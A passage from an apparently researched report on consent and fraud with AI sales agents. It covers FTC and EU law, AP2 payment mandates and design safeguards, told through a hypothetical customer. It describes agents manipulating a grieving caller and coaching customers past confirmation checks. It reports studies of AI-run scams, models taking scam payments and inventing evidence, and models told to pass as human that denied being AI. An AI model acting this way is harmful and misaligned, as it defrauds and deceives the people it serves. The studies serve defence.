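In October 2024 the FTC adopted a much broader rule, known as "click to cancel". It would have covered negative options in every medium, including telephone and in-person sales, as Hinshaw's *Ask and You Shall Receive a Recurring Subscription* explains. Companies would have needed customers' separate consent to the negative option. They would have had to make cancelling as easy as signing up, and could not have forced customers who signed up without a chatbot to use one to cancel.

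The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the new rule on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply. It found that the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis, which the law requires when a rule will affect the economy by more than $100 million. The court did not rule that the consent or cancellation requirements were themselves unlawful.

The FTC restarted the rulemaking in March 2026. It has to give advance notice, publish a proposal and consider comments before adopting another final rule. Meanwhile, the 1973 rule remains in force, alongside ROSCA and the telephone-selling rules.

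Some cities and states have their own requirements. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). This would help Dana cancel once she noticed the charge, but it would not show that she had agreed to it.

The payment networks' private rules could help Dana sooner. Rijo notes that since April 2020 Visa has required sellers of free trials to send a receipt even if the customer pays nothing at first, and to send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge. The card statement must also identify the first charge as a converted trial. A customer who misunderstood the chat could use the link to cancel before she was charged, if the seller complied and she read the message. Visa makes these rules for the businesses that take its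 cards, so they don't give Dana a right to sue.

### When an agent says nothing false

The photo company could satisfy ROSCA and still manipulate Dana. Suppose its agent spends several minutes talking about how she would feel if she lost the pictures of her mother, then states the $15 price clearly, explains how to cancel and asks her to agree separately to the charge. She would know the terms, so her complaint would be about the influence on her decision, which ROSCA does not address directly.

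The FTC can also act against unfair practices. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. Small losses to many people can count as substantial injury. But the photo company could argue that Dana suffered no injury because she read the price and chose to pay it, or that she could easily have avoided any injury by saying no.

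California and EU law deal more directly with manipulative designs, although each rule below has a different limit.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal information | Agreement to the use of personal information that a business obtains through a dark pattern | Does not decide whether a customer owes money |
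| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses dealing with consumers | Misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair practices | The practice must be likely to affect a consumer's decision |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | Interfaces that deceive, manipulate or materially impair free and informed decisions | Exempts small platforms and practices that consumer or data-protection law already covers |
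| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Certain manipulative techniques and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it |

### California refuses to recognize some consent

California's privacy law defines consent so that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". If a business needs consent to use someone's personal information in a particular way, a yes obtained through a dark pattern does not give it permission. Colorado and Connecticut have similar provisions.

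The law defines a dark pattern as a user interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Under the state's regulations, a company's intent matters, but even without intent, an interface may be a dark pattern if the company learns that it impairs people's choices and does nothing about it. A photo company that kept a successful script after customers repeatedly misunderstood it would therefore have a weak defence if it said that nobody had planned the confusion.

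The regulations require choices to be symmetrical. For example, a business that asks permission to sell personal information cannot offer only "Yes" and "Ask me later", because the customer has no way to refuse. An agent that accepts a yes immediately but answers every no with another reason to agree would raise the same concern. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 for several violations, including a privacy tool that took two steps to refuse advertising cookies but only one to accept them all.

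In one version of Dana's call, the company later claimed permission to use her pictures in advertisements. She could argue that the agent hid this permission inside an offer of extra storage, so her "okay, sure" did not count as consent. But she could not use the privacy law's definition of consent to cancel the $15 charge. The law also allows many uses of information without prior consent, unless the person opts out.

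California's privacy law applies to for-profit businesses operating in the state that have annual revenue above $26.625 million, buy, sell or share information about at least 100,000 people or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The state enforces the rules on dark patterns, since individuals can sue under the law only over certain data breaches.

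California's separate law on automatic renewals is more useful for challenging the charge. It requires express affirmative consent to the renewal terms and prohibits contract wording that undermines a customer's ability to give it. For voice offers, the seller must disclose the terms at an audible volume and an understandable pace, close in time to the request for consent. Dana's agent mentioned the renewal in turn 5, then asked an unrelated question before seeking agreement in turn 6. That gap may be short enough to comply, but the agent's failure to state the price is harder to defend.

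### European rules on unfair influence

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive would probably cover more conversations like Dana's than any other EU law. It applies to web pages, chats and telephone calls, and prohibits misleading omissions as well as false statements. If the agent left out the $15 price, Dana would not need a special rule on AI.

The directive also prohibits aggressive practices, in which harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to make her take a decision she would not otherwise take. When deciding whether a practice is aggressive, authorities can consider whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair her judgment, and recent grief might qualify. If the agent brought up Dana's mother to make a sale, the parties would again dispute whether the company knew what its software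 had found.

Courts usually judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. This could be a poor standard for an agent that adjusts its words to one person. In guidance from 2021, the European Commission suggests that authorities can assess a highly personalized practice from the perspective of the individual it targeted. They could then ask how the remarks would affect someone in Dana's position, rather than most people with a photo account.

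In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice also accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. An Italian lender had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and the court held that offering two products together is not automatically aggressive or unfair. An agent that offers a repair together with a paid trial would therefore not break the law merely by combining them. The customer or authority would need to show how the combination was likely to distort the customer's decision.

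Since May 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. This makes the directive more useful to Dana than a law that only lets a regulator impose a fine, though she would still have to prove the practice under national rules.

The Digital Services Act has a narrower scope, though it sounds better suited to dark patterns. Article 25 covers online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, which store information for users and spread it to the public. It generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. A private photo-storage service or a shop that sells only its own goods would probably not qualify as a platform.

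Article 25 also does not apply to practices covered by the unfair-practices directive or the EU's data-protection law. Those laws cover much of what a sales agent might do, so Article 25 has a limited role, though it can still matter for other kinds of design. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it found that X's paid blue ticks misled people about whether the platform had verified an account.

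Financial services have stricter rules. Since June 2026, EU law has required countries to stop firms from using deceptive or manipulative interfaces when they sell consumers financial contracts at a distance. If a firm uses an online tool such as a chatbot, the customer can also ask to deal with a human before agreeing. This could help a loan applicant who suspects that the chatbot has not answered her question, but it is less useful if the chatbot has left her feeling that there is nothing more to ask.

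### When manipulation reaches the AI Act

One of the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To prove a violation, an authority must show that the technique was meant to materially distort someone's behaviour, or did so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also show that this led the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

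Dana's agent could meet the earlier conditions without causing significant harm, because a charge of $15 a month that she can cancel is unlikely to be significant by itself. The result could be different if an agent used her fear to make her borrow $20,000, or if a small recurring payment left a much poorer customer unable to pay rent. The law also refers to harm to groups, which might help an authority argue that thousands of small losses should be counted together. It does not set a sum of money at which harm becomes significant.

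A second prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with a similar requirement of significant harm. Grief is not listed, so Dana's loss alone would not bring her within this prohibition. An agent that targeted people with severe debts would be much more likely to fall under it.

Under the Act's introductory text, common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation, so a warm description of premium storage would be safe. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines accept that an AI system may learn manipulative techniques without its provider intending it. Companies that train agents on sales therefore could not rely only on not having instructed them to manipulate.

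The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although small companies face the lower of the two amounts. The Act does not itself cancel the contract, so a customer would need another law to get out of it, such as the unfair-practices directive or national contract law.

The European Commission's 2026 work programme also scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of the year. The public consultation on the act covered dark patterns, unfair personalization and difficulties with subscriptions. Existing consumer law can already reach misleading omissions, and the AI Act covers manipulation that is harmful enough. New rules could cover some of the conduct that falls between the two. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on them first, so customers like Dana will depend on the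 existing laws for some time.

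## What changes when the agent works for an attacker?

The photo company has a registered name, a bank account and customers it wants to keep, so Dana or a regulator can make it pay for misleading her. A criminal who imitates its support line is much harder to find. The criminal's agent doesn't need an agreement that a court would enforce, only for Dana to act before she finds out who is calling. An attacker usually wants one of three things from her:

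- a payment that she sends from her own account
- access to an account, which the attacker can then use without her
- a record, such as a recording or a logged click, that appears to show she agreed to a charge

When Dana sends the money herself, she usually knows the amount and decides to pay it, but is wrong about who will receive it or why. When she grants access, she may not realize that she is giving a stranger permission to do anything. A record can also be completely false, in which case she never agreed.

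### Scam conversations run by AI

Scams that rely on conversation need people to carry it on, which limits how many victims a gang can pursue. In romance-baiting, scammers spend weeks building a friendship or romance by text message before steering the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, many of them victims of trafficking, from the criminal groups that run these scams. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% did the scripted work of finding targets and winning their trust.

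All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Trafficked workers still cost less than the software, and senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could do the trust-building by having 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that added typing errors and delays. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%).

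With such a small sample, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The partners also recommended different apps for different reasons. The humans had six hours of training, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice. Installing a free app is also far less risky than transferring savings.

A phone scammer has less time to build trust, but a familiar voice can make up for that. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might. The highest figure was 36%, for the cloned voice of a sister in distress. The best AI voices were rated similarly to human voices, and 32.6% said they would or might comply with a human caller asking for a donation.

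These figures include people who were unsure, and nobody sent any money. Participants could also judge the call calmly because no frightened relative was waiting for an answer. The survey is therefore more useful for comparing voices than for predicting losses.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that a scammer paying US wages would lose about $27 an hour using human callers but make $1 to $3 an hour using three of the six AI voices. That profit would first have to cover the cost of building the system. The advantage over human callers may disappear where gangs pay their workers almost nothing.

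*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, an experimental system that uses a language model and a synthetic voice to hold live phone calls. In a test with 240 people, it persuaded many to reveal sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls.

An attacker also needs a model that will cooperate. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) instructed ten current models to offer free patio furniture online and get the buyer to pay for delivery in advance, a common scam in which the furniture never arrives. The instructions did not call it a scam or try to get around the models' safety training. Each model also played the buyers it was selling to. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

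The 61% measures the models' willingness to do the work, not how often people would pay, because the AI buyers were instructed to want the furniture and accept a delivery fee. A model could also have mistaken the task for an ordinary delivery job. But in 133 of the conversations that ended in payment, the seller had recognized a possible scam but took the money anyway.

The models differed widely. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually kept playing the seller but let the buyer pay on delivery, so it took advance payment in only 25. Kimi K3 took it in 99.

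The most careful buyers wanted evidence that the seller was a real person they could find, and they paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the model complied. The other three types of buyer paid in at least 87%. Some sellers invented the evidence. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations with the careful buyer, who paid every time. Dana would make the same mistake if she trusted a name and employee number the caller gave her.

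### How much fraud already involves AI?

The FBI first published a figure for AI-related losses in its internet crime report for 2025. It received 22,364 AI-related complaints that year, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Those losses were about 4% of the report's total of nearly $21 billion.

The FBI's $893 million category includes fake profiles, identity documents and cloned voices, all of which a human scammer can use, so the total does not measure how much AI agents obtained through conversation. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams account for $632 million of it. The FBI thinks the figure may be too low. Victims who did not realize AI was involved could not mention it, though others may have blamed AI wrongly.

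Other large totals cover fraud of every kind. Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to the FTC, but that total includes scams by human callers and by email. None of the official figures here shows how many people an AI agent persuaded to pay.

### The warning about a recorded "yes"

In March 2017 the FCC told people to hang up on callers who began with "Can you hear me?" The fear was that scammers would record the answer "yes" and use it as a voice signature to authorize charges (Kurtz, 2017, *Regulators Are Warning People Not to Fall For this Sneaky Phone Scam*). *"Can You Hear Me?" Scam Calls*, from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, adds that some companies share their customers' information, which could give a scammer an account to charge.

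There is little evidence that this has happened. The fact-checking site Snopes found no documented victim. For *Is the Can You Hear Me Robocall Phone Scam Real?*, Kirschner (2017) searched a database run by the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation, and found thousands of reports of the calls but no reports of a loss. A man in Seattle found an unexplained hotel charge on his card less than a day after such a call, but nothing else connected the two.

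The closest cases involve slamming, the unauthorized switching of telephone customers. An FTC spokesman told Kirschner about two companies whose callers posed as the customer's telephone provider or the post office. By Kirschner's account, the companies recorded people's answers, including "yes", and used the calls to fabricate evidence of permission. The law firm HWG (2016) describes a similar case where the FCC proposed a $29.6 million penalty.

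Other companies apparently didn't need the customer's voice. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2015) proposed a penalty of $9,065,000 against GPSPS, a long-distance company, after more than 150 complaints. FCC staff contacted ten complainants about the recordings GPSPS had offered as proof. All ten listened and said the voice did not belong to them or anyone in their household. On another recording, the speaker gave the name of a complainant's husband, who had been dead for seven years.

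Even a genuine recording can hide a deception. In another FCC case, a salesperson for Long Distance Consolidated Billing assured a customer that he represented AT&T and told the customer to trust him. The customer then completed the recorded verification. In a later case, the FCC upheld a finding that the company had not clearly told people that accepting its offer would change their carrier.

A recording of only the word "yes" proves even less than a recording of only the end of a call, because it leaves out the question. Dana could have been confirming her name or saying that she could hear the caller.

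Voice cloning makes the old warning less useful, because an attacker no longer needs the victim to say "yes". *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) explains that current software can produce new sentences in someone's voice from a short sample. A voicemail greeting might be enough to fake a recording of Dana accepting a price, a date and a payment method.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a voice clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified an AI voice only about 60% of the time.

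People also mistake real recordings for fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes a listening game in which 1,768 players correctly identified 71.2% of fake clips but only 64.1% of genuine ones. In a similar study in 2021, players correctly identified 72.7% of genuine clips. An honest company might therefore struggle to convince people that its recording is real, and a customer who regrets a purchase could falsely claim that someone cloned her voice.

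An automated detector did much better in the same game, with 94.5% accuracy, though such detectors often do worse on unfamiliar voice software.

### Approving access on a genuine screen

An attacker who wants access may not need a fake website. Suppose a caller who claims to work for the photo company asks Dana to let a repair app into her email account. Her email provider shows its usual permission request, and she approves it. The provider gives the app a digital key that works without her password. The screen is genuine and she clicks on purpose, but the caller has lied about who controls the app.

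Common precautions do not help much here. Dana is on the right website, and a second login code won't stop the attacker because she enters it herself. Changing her password later may not cancel the app's access either. She decided to let the photo company repair her account, but the provider's records show that she gave access to someone else's app.

Attackers have used this method against businesses. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) describes a campaign in the first half of 2025 in which callers persuaded employees to reveal login details and authorize an attacker-controlled version of legitimate software. In a security report summarized in Tech.co's *Voice-Based Phishing Sees a "Significant Surge"*, voice phishing accounted for 11% of the break-ins and email phishing for 6%. These figures cover voice phishing in general and do not show whether an AI or a person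 made the calls.

Approval fatigue may make people easier to deceive in this way. Once Dana discovers the deception, she can remove the app, but she can't get back copies of her emails or pictures. Rules on refunding payments don't cover that loss, because no money has left her account.

### Who made the payment?

When money leaves Dana's bank account, her right to get it back often depends on who sent it. Suppose the caller tricks her into reading out a login code, signs in as her and transfers $2,000. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its rules, Regulation E, this is an unauthorized transfer because the caller started it without her authority. Revealing the code does not change that, because the caller obtained it by fraud.

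The bank must generally refund her. She loses at most $50 if she reports the stolen login details within two business days of learning about the theft. She can lose up to $500 if she waits longer, and more if she fails to report the transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that lists it.

If the caller tells Dana the same story but persuades her to send the $2,000 herself, the Act generally gives her no right to a refund. She started the transfer, so it counts as authorized, even though the lie and the loss are the same. Separate rules for credit cards give customers more ways to dispute a charge.

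Many expensive scams depend on this kind of payment. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* describes fake security alerts, often appearing to come from a bank, that persuade people to move their money to protect it. The victims authorize these transfers themselves because they think they are preventing theft.

The distinction is partly justified. A bank has to follow its customers' instructions and usually can't know what someone has told them. But it may see warning signs that Dana can't, such as a newly opened receiving account that has collected money from several strangers that week.

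### Refund rules in Britain and the EU

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into sending money by domestic bank transfer, known as authorised push payment fraud. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The limit is £85,000 per claim, cut from a planned £415,000 after some banks raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. A bank can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or was particularly careless.

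Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), published by the Payment Systems Regulator, estimated that the policy had cut losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. The largest reductions came at firms that had previously had the most fraud. This is consistent with refunds giving banks a reason to prevent scams, although some of those firms might have improved anyway.

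The PSR (2026) has seen no sign that people have become significantly less cautious because they know the bank will refund them. By its count, victims got back £316 million in the refund scheme's first 18 months, or 88% of the money they lost in covered claims. The independent review counted differently and put the refund rate for covered claims at 97%.

For all claims, including those outside the scheme, the refund rate was only 65%, up from 54% before. The scheme does not cover payments to foreign accounts, among others. The regulator planned to consult in December 2026 on changes to the policy, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

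The scheme also excludes ordinary disputes with genuine sellers, so it would not refund Dana's original $15 subscription, even though she never decided to pay for it. In Britain, she could therefore have a clearer route to a refund from a criminal's bank than from the real photo company.

The EU's new rules are narrower. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank will have to refund the full amount if a fraudster poses as one of its employees and tricks a customer into approving a payment. To get the refund, the customer must report the fraud to the police and tell the bank. If a fraudster starts or changes the payment, the new rules treat it as unauthorized. The table compares what would happen with a bank transfer.

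| What happens | United States | United Kingdom | New EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses Dana's login details to send money | Bank generally refunds her | Bank generally refunds her | Bank generally refunds her |
| Dana sends money to a caller posing as her bank | No general federal right to a refund | Refund of up to £85,000 if the scheme covers the payment | Full refund if she tells the bank and the police |
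| Dana sends money to a caller posing as the photo company or a relative | No general federal right to a refund | Refund of up to £85,000 if the scheme covers the payment | The refund right for bank impersonation does not apply |

The cloned-sister scam, the most successful in the survey by Heiding and colleagues, is therefore outside the EU's special refund right. A European Parliament committee approved the new rules in May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). Linklaters expected a 21-month transition after the rules enter into force, so they are unlikely to apply before 2028.

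### Who can stop an attacker?

Most protections for honest sales depend on the seller's cooperation. An attacker won't disclose the real terms, preserve an accurate recording or honour a cancellation. The FCC requires companies to get permission before calling mobile phones with AI voices, but that rule won't stop someone who is already committing fraud. Dana could cancel a contract that an attacker had lied to obtain, but cancelling it wouldn't return money the attacker has moved abroad.

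Attackers can also imitate the safeguards. A caller can ask for the last four digits of a card or connect Dana to a fake verifier, and the extra step may make the call seem more official. Someone who has learned that careful companies read back the terms and wait for a clear yes might trust a criminal who does the same.

AI companies can block some of these uses, but friendly conversation gives their filters little to detect. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three moderation tools, none of which correctly identified the scam. One of the tools flagged 97.6% of a set of fake tax demands, which contained obvious threats. The researchers also told three models from 2024 and 2025 to pass as human, and none ever admitted to being AI when asked directly.

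The remaining defences depend on businesses that the attacker has to use. The bank that sends the money can question or delay a suspicious payment, and the EU's new rules will require the receiving bank to freeze one. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will have to compensate banks that refund the victims. The rules also cover some telecoms and hosting companies, according to PwC Legal.

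Telephone networks can cut off callers who ignore every other rule. The Washington Times (2023) reported that an operation selling vehicle warranties made more than 5 billion automated calls to 500 million numbers in three months of 2021. Two of its central figures were already banned from telemarketing for life. In July 2022 the FCC ordered all US telephone providers to stop carrying the operation's calls.

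False caller ID makes this harder. JD Supra's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* describes more than 9,500 calls to New Hampshire voters in 2024 that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice and displayed a local activist's home number. The case raised the question of how thoroughly a carrier must check that a caller is entitled to use a number.

Phone networks can detect thousands of similar calls more easily than a single call to Dana that imitates her sister's voice. If Dana believes that call, her bank may have the last chance to stop the payment.

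## Which designs make a yes better evidence of consent?

When Dana says yes, a bank or an honest seller can only estimate how likely she is to mean it. Some ways of asking give it much better evidence than others.

### How much does one yes prove?

Suppose the photo company's agent offers the premium plan to 100 callers. Twenty of them want it at $15 a month, and 95% of those say yes. The other 80 don't want to pay, but 10% of them say yes anyway because they are confused, distracted or trying to end the call. The company hears 27 yeses, of which 19 are meant, so a yes has about a 70% chance of being meant.

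The company then adds a confirmation step, a separate request to approve stated terms before the charge takes effect. Of the people who meant their yes, 95% complete this step, as do 10% of those who didn't. All these numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Meant | Unmeant | Share meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes to the agent | 19 | 8 | 70% |
| A yes and a separate check | 18.05 | 0.8 | 96% |
| A yes and a check the agent has coached people to pass | 18.05 | 6.4 | 74% |

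The separate check loses the company about one genuine sale and prevents about seven mistaken ones. Most of that benefit disappears if the agent tells callers, "You'll get a standard message, just say yes to it", and 80% of the people who hadn't meant to buy then pass the check.

The value of a check depends on how much more often people who mean yes pass it than people who don't. That ratio is 95 to 10 without coaching and 95 to 80 with coaching. Even a formal check adds no evidence if everyone passes it.

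The 10% may be optimistic, because it applies to people who have already said one careless yes. In Yan's simulated day with an assistant, 61% of those asked about each purchase approved travel insurance they had never requested. If 61% of the unmeant yeses passed the photo company's check, the share meant would be 79%. (Some of Yan's participants may have decided that they wanted the insurance.)

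The share of callers who want the product matters too. If only five in 100 wanted premium, a caller who said yes to the agent would have a 33% chance of meaning it, and the separate check would raise that to 83%. Few people who call about broken uploads are looking for a subscription, so a company needs stronger evidence from Dana than from someone who called to ask for premium.

### A confirmation the agent cannot reword

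An agent that asks for confirmation itself can make the question sound like a formality. Fixed software should ask instead, using the same words every time and taking the facts from the billing record that will produce the charge. Dana then has a chance to notice if the agent has promised her something different.

The confirmation should state the price, how often Dana will pay it, who will receive the money and which account it will come from. An on-screen confirmation could show that premium is free until July 4 and then costs $15 a month until she cancels, along with the photo company's name and the last digits of her card. She would choose between two buttons of equal size, "Pay $15 a month from July 4" and "Stay on the free plan".

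On a call, a recorded voice could read the same facts and then ask Dana how much she will pay each month after the free period, a question she can't answer with "okay". If she can't answer after hearing the terms twice, the software should leave her on the free plan. Asking for the price is a better test of understanding than asking for account digits, which she could recite without knowing what the plan costs. But speech software may transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty", and some customers who understand the offer will resent being tested.

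The agent could still coach her by saying, "It'll ask for a number, just say fifteen." The software can make this harder by asking at random for the price, the first payment date or the payee. To prepare her for all three questions, the agent would have to tell her most of the terms. The agent should also leave the conversation before the confirmation starts, as salespeople had to under the rules on switching telephone companies. If the agent is trained on confirmed sales, the company should search the transcripts for coaching, since the training will reward any phrase that gets people through the check.

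Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, already separates the agent from the confirmation. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the screen that obtains the user's consent to run on fixed code, without a language model. But the shopping agent still assembles what the screen displays, so the screen could accurately show a subscription that the user never asked for, and she would have to notice it.

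Fixed software may not be independent of the seller either. AP2 lets one company fill every role in a transaction, including shopping agent, shop and provider of the consent screen. A company could write a confirmation that misleads every customer in the same way, although a regulator could easily check the fixed wording.

### A warning during the conversation

The agent has already influenced Dana by the time she reaches a confirmation step. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested software that warns people earlier, while they are talking to a chatbot.

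One program puts a small animated dog beside the chat window. After each exchange, a separate language model checks for five patterns: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user didn't raise, and harmful advice. When it finds one, the dog barks, names the suspected pattern and asks the user to think about the message, without telling them what to choose.

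The researchers registered their predictions in advance and randomly assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Participants planned a trip to Paris and then researched a work presentation about social media. In each task, the chatbot had instructions to use all five patterns at set points, and participants made a choice after each attempt. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative nearby.

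| Protection | Share of steered choices in which people followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| A warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| A warning during the chat that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning produced a statistically significant fall compared with no protection. In the hotel choice, half of the unprotected group picked the worse hotel, and 13% of the group shown dismissable warnings did.

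Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. No form of protection significantly increased flagging or the awareness of manipulation that people reported afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognizing manipulation and resisting it may be separate abilities. A simpler explanation for the low flagging in the warned groups is that people had little reason to flag a message the dog had just barked at.

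The researchers had expected the compulsory written reply to work best, but it didn't. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, though with 30 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The software also accepted any text as a reply, so someone could type "ok" and carry on. The result is a reason to doubt that extra effort helps by itself, but it is weak evidence about a confirmation step where the user has to enter the price.

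Nearly a third of the warnings in the dismissable-warning group were apparently false. Per person, the detector raised about four alarms on messages with no planned manipulation and missed about 1.3 of the ten planned manipulations. The compliance rate counts only steered choices, so it can't show whether the warnings also made people turn down good suggestions.

Nobody in the study booked a hotel or paid for anything, so it measured steered choices, as the book experiment did. The study lasted only 30 to 40 minutes, and the dog's barking may lose its effect after a month of use. Still, the fall of 18 percentage points is larger than the uncertain benefit of "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment. A warning about one message, just before a choice, may be easier to act on than a standing label, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

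A watchdog program has to read the whole conversation, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive. They therefore want the program to run on the user's own device. They also point out that a program that changes people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation could itself be steering them, so an independent party should audit it.

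### Other safeguards and their costs

Different mistakes call for different safeguards.

| Safeguard | Where it helps most | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the terms back | The customer missed or misheard something | She can say "mm-hm" to this too |
| Delaying a large payment | Someone has frightened or rushed her | It also holds up real emergencies |
| Confirming through a second channel, such as a text after a call | She needs to see the terms, or the caller is an impostor | A caller who stays on the line can talk her through it |
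| Spending limits | Her assistant buys things while she is away | Any bad purchase below the limit goes through |
| Easy reversal | She notices the charge | It can't recover copied data or money that a criminal has moved |
| A signed record | The parties dispute what she approved | It records her approval, not her understanding |

A delay works best if the payment goes through only when the user approves it again. Suppose Dana's bank holds a $2,000 transfer until the next morning and then sends it unless she objects. The delay helps if she speaks to her sister in the meantime and learns that the caller was an impostor. But if she still believes the story or forgets about the transfer, the bank sends the money. Asking her to approve it again in the morning protects her better, though some payments will be late because people forget.

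Easy reversal suits small purchases because it doesn't interrupt anyone who meant to buy. But it doesn't help customers who haven't noticed the charge. Visa requires companies to send a cancellation link before a free trial's first charge, and they should state the price prominently when they send it. Companies could also stop charging customers who have never used the paid features until those customers confirm that they want the features.

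### Signed records of what a user authorized

If Dana's own assistant does the shopping, it can carry a signed statement of what she has allowed, which AP2 calls a mandate. When Dana is present, the shop first signs the exact order. She sees it on the consent screen and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The software links her approval to the order with a hash, a short code calculated from the order's contents. If anyone changes the order afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the shop must reject the order.

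If Dana will be away when the assistant makes a purchase, she signs limits in advance instead of an order. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can limit who receives the money, which card or account is used, the amount of a payment, the total budget and how often the assistant may reuse the permission. Dana might let the assistant spend up to $10 on photo storage from either of two companies, using one card. The assistant later signs the purchase with its own key, and the shop and the payment companies check it against her limits, so a $15 order would fail.

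According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent must tell the user what it thinks they want to buy, and the user must approve that before the agent can act alone. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request can bring the user back to confirm. The documentation also recommends that the permission expire as soon as the task allows, which leaves less time for anyone to misuse it.

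This is much better evidence than a recording of "okay, sure", but only of what Dana approved. In the security analysis *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found that valid signatures do not guarantee that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has already manipulated the information the agent used. They built their own test system because no complete public version of AP2 was available.

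Limits also protect only against what they cover. A $10 limit on today's payment would not stop a free trial from charging $15 a month later, unless the signed terms cover renewals. And a limit may appear on the consent screen but not in the signature that moves the money. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) examines this gap in payments from cryptocurrency wallets, where a limit left out of the signature holds only if whoever has the signature chooses to respect it. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) proves that, to stay within the user's permission, the signed payment must restrict the recipient, the total amount and the time.

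Some signatures in these systems don't come from the user. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, another design for agent purchases, uses signed requests to make checkouts more reliable, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026). Such a signature helps a shop check which software sent the order, but not whether a person wanted it.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its login standards, is still developing payment specifications for AI agents, according to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026 and has contributed the protocol to the Alliance. The specifications will also draw on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which puts a customer's identity, her instructions and the outcome into one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

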